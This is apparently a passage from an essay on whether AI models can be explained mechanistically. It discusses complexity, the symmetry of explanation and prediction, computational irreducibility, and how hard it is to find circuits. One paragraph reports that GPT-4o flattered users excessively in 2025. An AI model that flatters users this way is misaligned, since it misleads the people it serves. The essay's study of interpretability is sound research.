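Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity spread across many neurons. For example, a researcher might find a pattern that goes with honesty and strengthen it to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the method for this, as well as to make models forget potentially dangerous knowledge and to make them harder to attack. None of these uses required a full account of what every neuron does.

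The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but many of their computer models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. This still explains the weather by its parts and what they do, just as a locksmith explains a lock by its pins and springs without describing their molecules.

Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure summarise them well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes emergence in a similar way, as a system having higher-level properties that people can describe by replacing a very detailed mechanism with a few variables. This definition makes emergence something that helps people understand a system, whereas for Cilliers it marked what people couldn't predict from the parts. But temperature works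 as a summary because molecules move haphazardly, which is Weaver's disorganised complexity. Training organises a neural network, so a few variables may not summarise it. A top-down researcher has to find those variables, which could be as hard as finding circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may not know why she chose one parking space over the one next to it. They conclude that it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI model's reasoning. But the driver's example shows only that people are poor at observing themselves. Physiologists have explained much of how the liver works by studying it from outside, even though nobody can feel how their own liver works.

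Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument from experiments in which models behaved much the same after researchers removed whole layers. They take this to show that single components reveal much less than the organisation between them. The experiments do show that removing a part can be a misleading test of what it does. However, a jumbo jet can keep flying after losing one of its four engines, and that doesn't make engines the wrong thing to study. Redundant parts make a mechanism harder to find by ablation, but complicated machines have them too.

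### What biologists do with complex systems

Biology is a better comparison for modern AI systems than weather is, because organisms are organised and nobody designed them. It also suggests that complex systems can have mechanisms worth looking for. Biologists worked out how cells make proteins without trying to explain the whole cell in terms of subatomic particles.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) proposes studying AI models as biologists study organisms. Researchers break a behaviour down into smaller tasks, look for the parts that seem to perform each one, and interfere with those parts to test whether they do. The paper's main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, an image-classification network. Olah's team found neurons that responded to curves and traced their connections back towards the input. Early neurons detected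 simple striped patterns, later ones combined these into lines and rough curves, and others combined those into curves.

The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves in different colours and fillings, and the neurons still responded. One member of the team then used what they had learned to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. The original detector had more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe what it did in a few English sentences.

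The hand-built copy is strong evidence for the explanation, because a copy based on a wrong explanation probably wouldn't have worked. It shows that training can produce parts that people can understand, even though nobody planned them, but it doesn't establish that most of a network is like this. Curves are simple visual features detected near the start of an image network, and nobody can define sarcasm or good legal advice as precisely as a curve.

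Another of Kästner and Crook's examples shows why such work could be useful. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this. Researchers looking inside CLIP found neurons that responded to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict in other pictures.

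Kästner and Crook reply to several objections that bear on the complexity argument. The first is that models are too large to study. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and nobody could examine them one by one. They answer that nobody needs to, because the same patterns recur and a single pattern can involve many parameters. The second is that research will always lag behind new models. They expect some findings to carry over, partly because developers increasingly use similar architectures. The third is that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook respond that researchers have complete access to a network, a point Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress. That access is a large advantage, though it applies much more to the frozen model than to an agent on the open internet.

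In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts calls neural networks "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. "Designed" goes too far, since nobody designed the weights. "Deterministic" is fair if it means that the network always computes the same probabilities from the same text. The program usually picks the next token partly at random, but developers can control that step.

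Potts also concedes to the sceptics that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or fix it. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice is fairly similar, although they would spend less on mechanistic research.

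The disagreement is also partly about words. Hendrycks and Hiscott present representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, while Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability. Under Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, a pattern spread over a thousand neurons could be a part if it does something identifiable and researchers can say how it fits with the rest. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone will find enough such parts, and in how much detail.

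### Kind, degree or present knowledge

Cilliers admits that the distinction between complicated and complex systems is hard to maintain. If nothing mystical happens in a complex system, its small interactions obey ordinary cause and effect. Rules could in principle describe them all, so "at bottom, everything is only complicated". He keeps the distinction as a useful tool for analysis, though one that doesn't always hold in practice.

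In a review of Cilliers's book, the philosopher David Spurrett (1999) raised a related puzzle about his old laptop. The laptop was a complicated machine that followed rules, but it could run a neural network, which Cilliers treated as complex, so a merely complicated system seemed to contain a complex one. Language models have made this puzzle common. Engineers can explain the chips in a data centre, but nobody can fully explain the model running on them. So whether something is complex depends partly on which description of it people want to understand.

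Complexity is better treated as a matter of degree. According to *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012), Simon and later philosophers of biology placed systems on a scale from fully decomposable to not decomposable at all, with nearly decomposable ones in between. Where a system falls also depends on how much accuracy people need. In Simon's building, one thermometer per room is good enough for planning the heating but not for finding out which cubicle was warm this morning. Likewise, a rough division of a language model into parts might explain how it usually handles French but not why it got one particular sentence wrong.

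Whether a system is called complex also depends on what people currently know about it. In 1948 Weaver listed the nature of the gene among his problems of organised complexity. Within twenty years biologists knew what genes were made of and how cells read them, though genes had not become any simpler. The label sometimes lasts, as with the price of wheat, which was also on Weaver's list and which economists still can't predict reliably.

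Simon saw a difficulty that more research might not remove. People may understand so much of the world because it is nearly decomposable, or it may seem nearly decomposable because they overlook the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, and for systems in nature he could support it with the watchmaker argument. That argument is much weaker for neural networks. Researchers who look for tidy circuits will tend to find the tidy parts of a model, which may not be typical. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that people can inspect portions of a current model without knowing "what sort of mathematical object the whole machine has become".

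## Whether explaining and predicting are the same thing

Economists can't reliably predict the price of wheat, but after it jumps they can often say why. In the autumn of 1946, cotton prices fell so fast that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a big speculator in New Orleans, who had started selling because he feared he held too much cotton, and smaller speculators who then panicked and sold too. If an explanation must be something people could have used to predict the event, the newspapers probably didn't have one.

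Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that a complete explanation has the same logical form as a prediction. If they were right, every surprise from an AI model would show that nobody could fully explain the model.

Their first example is a thermometer. Someone plunges it into hot water, and the mercury drops slightly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms up too, and it climbs because it expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines general laws, such as how much mercury and glass expand, with facts about the particular case, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube and that the water is hot. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

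- The event follows logically from the laws and facts.
- The argument needs at least one general law.
- People can test the laws and facts, at least in principle.
- The laws and facts are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanation to be true. If new evidence shows that a widely accepted account was false, they would say that it had never been a correct explanation. By this standard, Gamow's scheme for how cells make proteins never explained anything.

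Anyone who knew the same laws and facts beforehand could have predicted that the mercury would drop and then rise. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explaining and predicting differ only in whether the person already knows the outcome. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. A burst tyre may be why a speeding car overturned, but plenty of cars with burst tyres stay upright, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the tyre alone.

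### Predictions that explain nothing

The symmetry thesis holds that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim is easier to refute. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon gives the example of a barometer. If a storm always follows a sharp drop in the reading, the barometer is an excellent way to predict storms. But it doesn't explain them, because the state of the atmosphere causes both the drop and the storm.

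Salmon credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with an example about a flagpole. Say the pole is 10 metres tall and stands on level ground, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

10 ÷ tan 30° ≈ 17.3 metres.

This explains why the shadow is 17.3 metres long. But someone who knew only the shadow's length and the sun's position could work backwards to the pole's height, since 17.3 × tan 30° ≈ 10. That argument also deduces its conclusion from a true law and true facts, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, because the pole's height comes from how somebody made it.

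In another of Salmon's examples, someone casts a spell on table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the spell can be a premise in a valid argument that this salt will dissolve. But ordinary salt dissolves too, so the spell made no difference.

Language models have a similar problem with relevance. Given a frozen model, the text it received and a record of any random choices, anyone who works through the arithmetic can deduce its exact output. If this deduction includes a law about how the chips behave, it arguably meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, so by their standard engineers can already explain every answer the model gives. But, like the giant mathematical function that Millière and Buckner described, the deduction doesn't separate the weights that mattered to a particular answer from the ones that hardly affected it. The conditions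 don't require that separation, which is a good reason to think they are too weak.

### Explanations that come too late

The claim that every good explanation could have served as a prediction is harder to refute. The philosopher Michael Scriven tried in 1959, arguing that biologists can use the theory of evolution to explain what has evolved but not to predict what will evolve.

Salmon also describes Scriven's example of paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so the syphilis seems to explain why a particular patient has paresis. But only about a quarter of them develop it, so a doctor asked beforehand should have predicted that the patient wouldn't.

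Hempel replied that the syphilis doesn't explain the paresis by itself, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won a lottery, even though only people who buy tickets can win. His reply is right if the patient wants to know why she got paresis when three other people with syphilis didn't, but it seems wrong if she wants to know why she got it when her healthy neighbour didn't.

Some events may have no explanation of the kind Hempel wanted. An atom of uranium-238 has about 1 chance in 6.5 billion of decaying in any given year. Physicists can derive that chance from quantum mechanics, but on the standard view nothing about the atom determines when it will decay. Language models raise a similar issue when the program picks tokens partly at random. If a model gives the word "purple" a probability of 2 per cent and the program picks it, a researcher could hope to explain the 2 per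 cent by studying the model, but not the pick, which came from a random number generator.

Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, reports that most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. She thinks they were right to, but that they then neglected prediction altogether. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he cut a passage that attributed the importance of explanation to prediction. Douglas proposes a weaker rule, that an explanation should lead to new predictions people can test, even if it did not predict the event it explains. Rudyard Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this test because it leads to no such predictions.

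The theory of evolution does much better. Biologists can use it to predict that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, though they can't use it to forecast the next species of finch. In 2004 palaeontologists looking for a link between fish and land animals found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with limb-like fins. They had chosen to search in the Canadian Arctic because the rocks there were about the right age.

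Douglas's rule may still be too strict for events that happened only once. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, points out that researchers who study the distant past often accept explanations without any successful predictions, and that the predictions they do make are usually too vague to test an explanation well. Someone investigating a strange answer from a frozen AI model has less reason to accept an explanation without successful predictions, because she can rerun the model.

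### Four combinations

People can explain some things without being able to predict them, and the reverse:

| | People can predict it | People can't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| People can explain it | Eclipses | Earthquakes |
| People can't explain it | Tides before Newton | Ball lightning |

Modern astronomers know how the earth and moon move, and they can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Babylonian astronomers also predicted eclipses. They had noticed that eclipses tend to recur after about 18 years, but they didn't have the modern explanation. So where something belongs in the table depends on who is trying to explain it and when.

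Seismologists explain most earthquakes by the slow movement of the plates that make up the earth's surface. Friction locks the rock on either side of a fault, strain builds up as the plates keep moving, and eventually the fault slips. But nobody can predict exactly when. Between 1857 and 1966, six moderate earthquakes struck near Parkfield, California, about 22 years apart on average. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey forecast another there by 1993. An earthquake of roughly the forecast size struck there in 2004.

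Before Newton, people could predict tides but couldn't explain them. A thirteenth-century table for London Bridge gives the time of high water on each day of the lunar month. Each day's time is 48 minutes later than the last, which is 24 hours divided by 30 days. If high water came at noon, the table would put it at 8 p.m. ten days later.

In 1687 Isaac Newton explained why tides follow the moon. The moon's gravity pulls hardest on the near side of the earth and least on the far side, and this difference stretches the oceans into two bulges. Even with this explanation, people who make tide tables still use measurements from each port, because the shape of the coast and the sea bed affects tides so much.

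People can neither explain nor predict ball lightning. Witnesses have long reported glowing balls that float for a few seconds during thunderstorms. Scientists have proposed many explanations but haven't agreed on one, and nobody can say where the next ball will appear.

### Knowing the principle but not the details

People's understanding of earthquakes is what the economist Friedrich Hayek called an "explanation of the principle". In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he argued that scientists who study systems with very many interacting parts can often give only this kind of explanation. They know how a kind of pattern arises but can't find out enough about a particular case to forecast its details. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes Hayek describing this as explaining "merely … the appearance of certain patterns or orders" rather than individual events.

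Hayek's main example was evolution, the theory Scriven had used against Hempel. Hayek agreed that biologists can't use it to predict which species will appear. But he pointed out that they can use it to rule things out, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Evidence can therefore disprove an explanation of the principle.

Snowflakes, one of Amodei's examples of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, fit Hayek's description well. Water molecules in ice form a six-sided lattice, which is why snow crystals usually have six sides or arms. The crystals tend to grow as thin plates at about −2°C, as needles or columns near −5°C, and as plates or branching stars at about −15°C. A falling crystal passes through air of varying temperature and humidity, and no one can measure these changes closely enough to predict every branch. But a physicist can grow needles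 in a laboratory by setting the right conditions.

Amodei's list also includes cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. People know these rules completely, but for some automata, the only way to find out what the grid will look like after a million steps seems to be running every step. This property is called computational irreducibility.

It is less clear that anyone can explain the principle for language models. Developers know how training produces a model, but that doesn't explain how the model works, much as knowing that natural selection produced the heart doesn't explain how the heart works. In 1628, William Harvey showed how the heart circulates blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so people can have either explanation without the other. Explaining in principle how a model translates a sentence would require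 knowing what kind of mechanism does the translating. Amodei doesn't claim to know this, and in the same footnote he calls people's understanding of the mechanisms that emerge from training "poor".

### What opacity gets in the way of

Paul Humphreys developed his definition of opacity by thinking about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he argued that simulations raise new issues for the philosophy of science, including that nobody can follow all the steps between input and output. A person who checked one calculation a second, day and night, would need about 32,000 years to check a trillion of them. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, so a person can know some of the steps without knowing them all.

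Weather forecasters can't follow every step of their simulations, but they know the equations the program solves and can use them to explain a storm. So people can sometimes explain a result without following every step that produced it. But nobody has comparable equations for how a language model recognises sarcasm.

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) helps to show what is missing. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

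- Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm that the whole system follows.
- Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

Ordinary software can lack run transparency, which is knowledge of how a program actually ran on a particular occasion, even when people understand its algorithm and code. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes gave wrong answers when dividing. Someone could have understood every line of a program running on the chip and still not known why the result was wrong. A language model has almost the opposite problem, because its engineers have run transparency but mostly lack functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm the model carries out.

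Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) is about whether people can use an opaque model to understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than opacity. Her examples include a network that classifies photographs of skin marks as cancerous or harmless and another that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Both are opaque, but doctors have good evidence that a mark's appearance is a sign of cancer, whereas there is little evidence for the theory that the other network's creators used to connect faces with orientation. Sullivan concludes that the skin network can do more for people's understanding.

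It may be hard to establish such a link without looking inside the model, though. In 2018 Akhila Narla and colleagues reported that their skin cancer classifier was more likely to label a mark cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the marks that worry them. The medical evidence connects cancer with how a mark looks, not with rulers, so somebody has to check which of these the network is using. Sullivan's argument also doesn't make the network easier to explain, since a doctor could learn something about skin cancer from it and still have no idea how it works.

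### What would have made a difference

People can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, but pushing down the needle won't bring one on. Cutting a metre off a flagpole will shorten its shadow, but removing the shadow with a bright lamp won't shorten the pole. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this sort of contrast. On his view, a good explanation lets people work out what would happen if someone changed the things it mentions. Williams and colleagues draw on his work for their view of mechanistic explanations. Such an explanation needn't let people predict when something will happen, but it must let them predict what would make a difference to it.

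The standard explanation of earthquakes does well by this measure. Around 1970, US Geological Survey scientists pumped water in and out of wells near a fault at an oil field in Rangely, Colorado. They expected high water pressure to reduce the friction holding the fault in place. Earthquakes became frequent when the pressure rose above a certain level and nearly stopped when the scientists lowered the pressure. The scientists still couldn't have predicted the day of any particular earthquake.

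Newton's explanation of the tides implies that the moon's tidal force would be an eighth as strong at twice the distance, because the force falls with the cube of the distance. Nobody can move the moon to test this, but the theory still gives an answer that no one could have worked out from the London Bridge table.

Non-causal explanations are a harder test for Woodward's view. Douglas takes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone throws a lot of sticks in the air and photographs them as they tumble, more will be close to horizontal than close to vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. If every direction is equally likely, about 71 per cent will be within 45 degrees of horizontal (sin 45° ≈ 0.71). No one can intervene on geometry, but we can still use this explanation to predict the effect of a change. If someone dropped the sticks between two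 close sheets of glass, so that they could turn only in one plane, the same reasoning implies that the share would fall to 50 per cent.

It seems reasonable to require an explanation to predict the effects of interventions, but such predictions aren't enough for a mechanistic explanation. An anaesthetist can predict what a higher dose will do without knowing how the drug makes a patient unconscious. To test an account of the mechanism, researchers have to change the mechanism's parts.

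A person can predict a program's output correctly while being wrong about how the program works. For example, one program adds up the numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, and anyone who knows the formula can predict this. If someone pauses each program just before its last step and adds 1 to the number it has reached, the outputs differ. The adding program goes from 4,950 to 4,951, adds 100 and prints 5,051. The other goes from 10,100 to 10,101, halves it and prints 5,050.5. A person who thought the adding program used the formula would predict its normal output correctly but would wrongly expect it to print 5,050.5 after the change.

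Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's. They count an explanation as more faithful the more closely the activations it implies at each layer match the model's own, over a given range of inputs.

Suppose an AI model summarises a contract and gets a date wrong. This is a failure of prediction alone only if engineers understood the mechanism but couldn't have known which contract a customer would upload, which token the random number generator would pick, or how a long series of steps would turn out. In that case, they can afterwards identify the parts that produced the wrong date, say what change to them would have produced the right one, and confirm it by making the change.

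If the engineers have the contract, the weights and a complete record of the run, and still can't do this, that is a failure of explanation. But they may be good at prediction. If tests show that the model gets a date wrong in 2 per cent of contracts, a law firm can expect about 20 such mistakes in every 1,000 similar contracts. That estimate would help the firm decide how many summaries to check, but it wouldn't explain any of the mistakes.

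An explanation also fails, however convincing it sounds, if changing the model doesn't have the effect it predicts. One failed test may not be conclusive, because another part of the model may have taken over from the part the engineers changed. They can check this by finding the backup, predicting what will happen when both parts are switched off, and testing that prediction. If they have to propose a new backup after every failed test, they probably have the mechanism wrong.

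## What mathematics says about the limits of explanation

When engineers can't explain why a model got a date wrong, they may need better methods, or the explanation may be impossible to find. Critics of mechanistic interpretability sometimes use mathematics to argue that finding such explanations is impossible, or at least hopelessly impractical. The mathematics is mostly sound, but their conclusions tend to go beyond what it proves.

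### A simple rule with no known shortcut

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has spent decades studying programs simple enough to run with a pencil. One of them, Rule 30, starts with a row of cells that are all 0 except for a single 1. To fill in a cell in the next row, look at the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Count the left neighbour twice and add the other two. The new cell is 1 if the total is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. The first five rows are:

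```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of the third row, for example, is 0 because all three cells above it are 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and goes on looking like a series of coin tosses. Its first billion cells contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether anyone can find the nth cell with less than about n steps of work. Finding the millionth cell by running the rule takes about a trillion updates (a million squared). All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page by enthusiasts working on the problem.

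Other rules do have shortcuts. Suppose a new cell is 1 if the left and right neighbours above it differ, and 0 if they match. The starting row is symmetrical and the rule treats left and right alike, so every later row is symmetrical. The middle cell's two neighbours therefore always match, and the middle column is 0 in every row after the first. This argument gives the millionth cell in the column without any calculation and explains why it is 0.

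Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, meaning that it has no shortcut like this. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to work out a distant digit of pi without working out all the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. Mathematicians have proved a limit for a related program, Rule 110. Matthew Cook showed that it can run any computer program given the right starting row, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no method can answer every question about what Rule 110 will eventually do, though people may still be able to answer such questions for a particular starting row.

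Even Rule 30 has predictable parts. If the first row is row 0, then rows 2, 6, 10 and every fourth row after that end in 1001, and a short proof shows that they always will. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility" and thinks every irreducible system has some.

### Applying irreducibility to AI

Since at least 2022, critics of interpretability have compared an advanced AI agent in its surroundings to an ecosystem, which they take to be computationally irreducible. If the comparison holds, the quickest way to find out what the agent will do is to run it in exactly those surroundings, so studying its circuits won't give researchers a shortcut. The critics point to the Human Brain Project, a European effort that set out to simulate a brain in detail and fell far short. They expect more from rough, general predictions, such as those economists make with game theory.

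In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram reached a similar conclusion by experimenting with very simple trainable systems. One was a grid in which each cell followed either of two rules. To find a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps before dying out, his program repeatedly changed one cell's rule at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Different runs produced different solutions, and most had no mechanism that Wolfram could see. He could make a simple solution by hand, putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the random changes usually missed it.

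Wolfram compares a trained system to a wall built from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available, so he doesn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained system does.

The experiment suggests that a task with a simple solution can still produce a model with a messy one. But Wolfram judged mostly by eye that his grids had no mechanism, and he expects them to be irreducible but has not proved it. Training can also produce parts that people understand, such as the curve detectors that Olah's team described in a few sentences. These may be what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. He accepts that trained systems have them but doubts that they will always be about things people want to know.

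Irreducibility also doesn't fit a single pass through a language model well, because it concerns how the work grows as a process runs longer, and one pass has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). A layer of neurons can compute one step of Rule 30, because the rule only requires adding three cells with weights 2, 1 and 1 and checking the total. If the total is *s*, four neurons can calculate *s*, *s* − 1, *s* − 2 and *s* − 3, replacing negative results with zero. Taking the first, subtracting the next two and adding the last gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 for totals of 0 to 4, as the rule requires. A 96-layer network built this way could run at most 96 steps of Rule 30 in one pass.

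An agent has no fixed limit on how many layers it runs in sequence, because the model runs again for every token. A 96-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 960,000 layers one after another. An agent that works for hours may write far more tokens, and it also reacts to web pages and people that nobody can simulate in advance. Plausibly, no one can reliably predict every step such an agent will take without running it.

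Irreducibility, however, mainly limits prediction. Ecologists who consider ecosystems irreducible say that people can often explain events in hindsight. Anyone who has the rows of Rule 30 on paper can trace why a cell is 1 and work out what would have happened if an earlier cell had been different. But the trace for the millionth cell would be too long for anyone to grasp, so irreducibility can also rule out a *short* explanation.

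### Two terabytes of weights and one page of text

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A page of plain text is about three kilobytes, so two terabytes of text would fill more than 600 million pages. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce such a model to an explanation of under a kilobyte, or roughly a paragraph. They argue that if someone could, developers could probably have made the model itself far smaller.

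Counting gives this argument some support. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible one-kilobyte texts, compared with 2^16,000,000,000,000 possible two-terabyte files. Each text can specify at most one file exactly, so nearly all the files have no one-kilobyte description. Fewer than one file in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the file itself.

Explaining a model doesn't require reproducing its file exactly. In an ordinary layer of 1,000 neurons, an engineer can shuffle the neurons, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. Recording one of the possible orders takes about 8,500 bits, so more than a kilobyte of the file records only the order of the neurons in that layer.

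A short description can also fail to explain what it describes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its training code, including the seed for the random numbers, is much shorter than its weights. Running that code again, with every step exactly the same, would produce the same weights. In that sense the code describes AlphaZero completely, but reading it doesn't reveal why AlphaZero gave up a bishop in a particular game.

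A language model's weights may also take up so much space partly because they store a huge number of facts. A city's telephone directory might have a million entries, but one sentence can explain how it works: the names are in alphabetical order, with a number next to each. Some researchers think language models recall facts in a roughly similar way. A neuron becomes active when the text matches a pattern (the key), such as a mention of the Eiffel Tower, and then adds related information (the value), such as Paris, to the model's running totals. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) mentions such key-value mechanisms as a possible way to connect circuits to algorithms that people can understand.

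An account of how a model recalls facts could therefore fit on a page without listing the facts. It would leave out the model's stored figure for the population of Ghana, for example, but a researcher could look up that entry separately. However, nobody knows how much of a frontier model consists of stored facts, and an ability such as recognising sarcasm may not divide so neatly into one procedure and many entries.

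Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago. This is decent evidence that no such rules are easy to find. But Olah's colleague wrote a curve detector by hand after studying a trained one, so people can sometimes understand a method they hadn't managed to invent.

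The point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation covers the usual cases but leaves out the unusual ones. "Add *-ed*" explains the past tense of most English verbs but fails for *be*, *have* and *go*, which are among the most common. An explanation of how a model usually handles chemistry questions could be correct and still miss the one odd phrasing that gets the model to describe a nerve agent, and that phrasing may matter most for safety.

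Even so, an explanation doesn't need to fit in one person's head. The core of the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and no programmer remembers them all. Different people maintain different parts, and a programmer who needs to understand one part can read it. An explanation of a language model could be just as long if people could find and understand the pages they needed. That would satisfy Weber's version of the expectation, that people could find out if they wished. But the model would have to divide into parts that people can understand separately, and we can't tell from the size of its file whether it does.

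### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a short, accurate explanation of some behaviour exists, there may be too many possibilities for researchers to check to find it. A network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion different groups of ten neurons. A computer testing a million groups a second would take about 200 days to test them all. With 1,000 neurons, the same search would take about 8 billion years.

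A cleverer method might avoid most of this work. Adolfi and colleagues studied when such a method can exist, using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that deals with how much work problems require. They treated a circuit as a group of neurons and asked, for example, how hard it is to find a small circuit that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is off. Their results depend heavily on the exact question:

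| What researchers want to find | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A small group of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A working circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't do without | Fast method exists | Unknown |

Answers to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit could mean considering every input. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem stays hard when the network is shallow, or when researchers accept a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

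It is much easier to find a working circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without. In a network of 1,000 neurons, for example, a researcher can put the neurons in a fixed order and switch off the first 500. If the network still gives its usual output, she tries the first 750, and if not, the first 250. Because the output is preserved with no neurons off and lost with all of them off, about ten tests will give her a circuit that works and a neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. It may still contain hundreds of neurons that make no difference to the output, just as the spell in Salmon's example makes no difference to whether the salt dissolves.

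Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automated methods find circuits of this sort. One method from 2023 removes a network's components one at a time, leaving each out if the behaviour hardly changes. It runs so quickly that it is unlikely to solve the NP-complete version of the problem. This could explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that works well on their test sentences but fails on others. Adolfi and colleagues also identify another fast search, for neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, but finding such a neuron doesn't establish that the network uses it.

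These hardness results all concern the worst case. The proofs show that any fast method would fail on some networks, assuming the usual beliefs about NP-complete problems are right, but a trained network might be much easier to analyze. Engineers who check chip designs routinely use software to solve large cases of satisfiability, an NP-complete problem that asks whether any set of true-or-false choices meets a list of conditions. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can convert the search for a small circuit on one known input into this problem and try the same software. They doubt that real networks are generally easy, because existing methods have had mixed results, but they write that their findings should not "paralyze" interpretability research.

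The proofs cover plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. Transformers contain blocks of this kind, so the results matter for language models too. Other researchers are working on methods with provable guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, covers such methods for automated circuit discovery.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who find a promising explanation also need to know whether it is the right one. For example, a good language model continues the text "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a drink to" with "Ann". One possible algorithm is to determine whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name.

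Researchers can test whether a model works this way by using a second text, "Carla and Dev went out. Carla gave a drink to", in which the giver is named first. They copy whatever seems to represent "the giver was named first" from the model's run on this text into its run on the text about Ann and Bob. If the model does work this way, it should now answer "Bob".

To make the swap, researchers need a way to translate between the model's activations and the algorithm's steps. They might assume that particular neurons store the result of a step, or that a weighted sum of many activations does. They could also allow any translation, including one performed by another neural network.

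Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this last option makes the test meaningless under certain conditions, because any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that performs it. The most important conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs, and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activations that would lead to it. The translation can then identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to produce that answer. Because the translation works out the answer itself, the test succeeds whatever method the network uses.

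Codebreaking has a similar problem. If a codebreaker can shift each letter by a different amount, she can decode the same six letters as ATTACK or DEFEND, depending only on the shifts she chooses.

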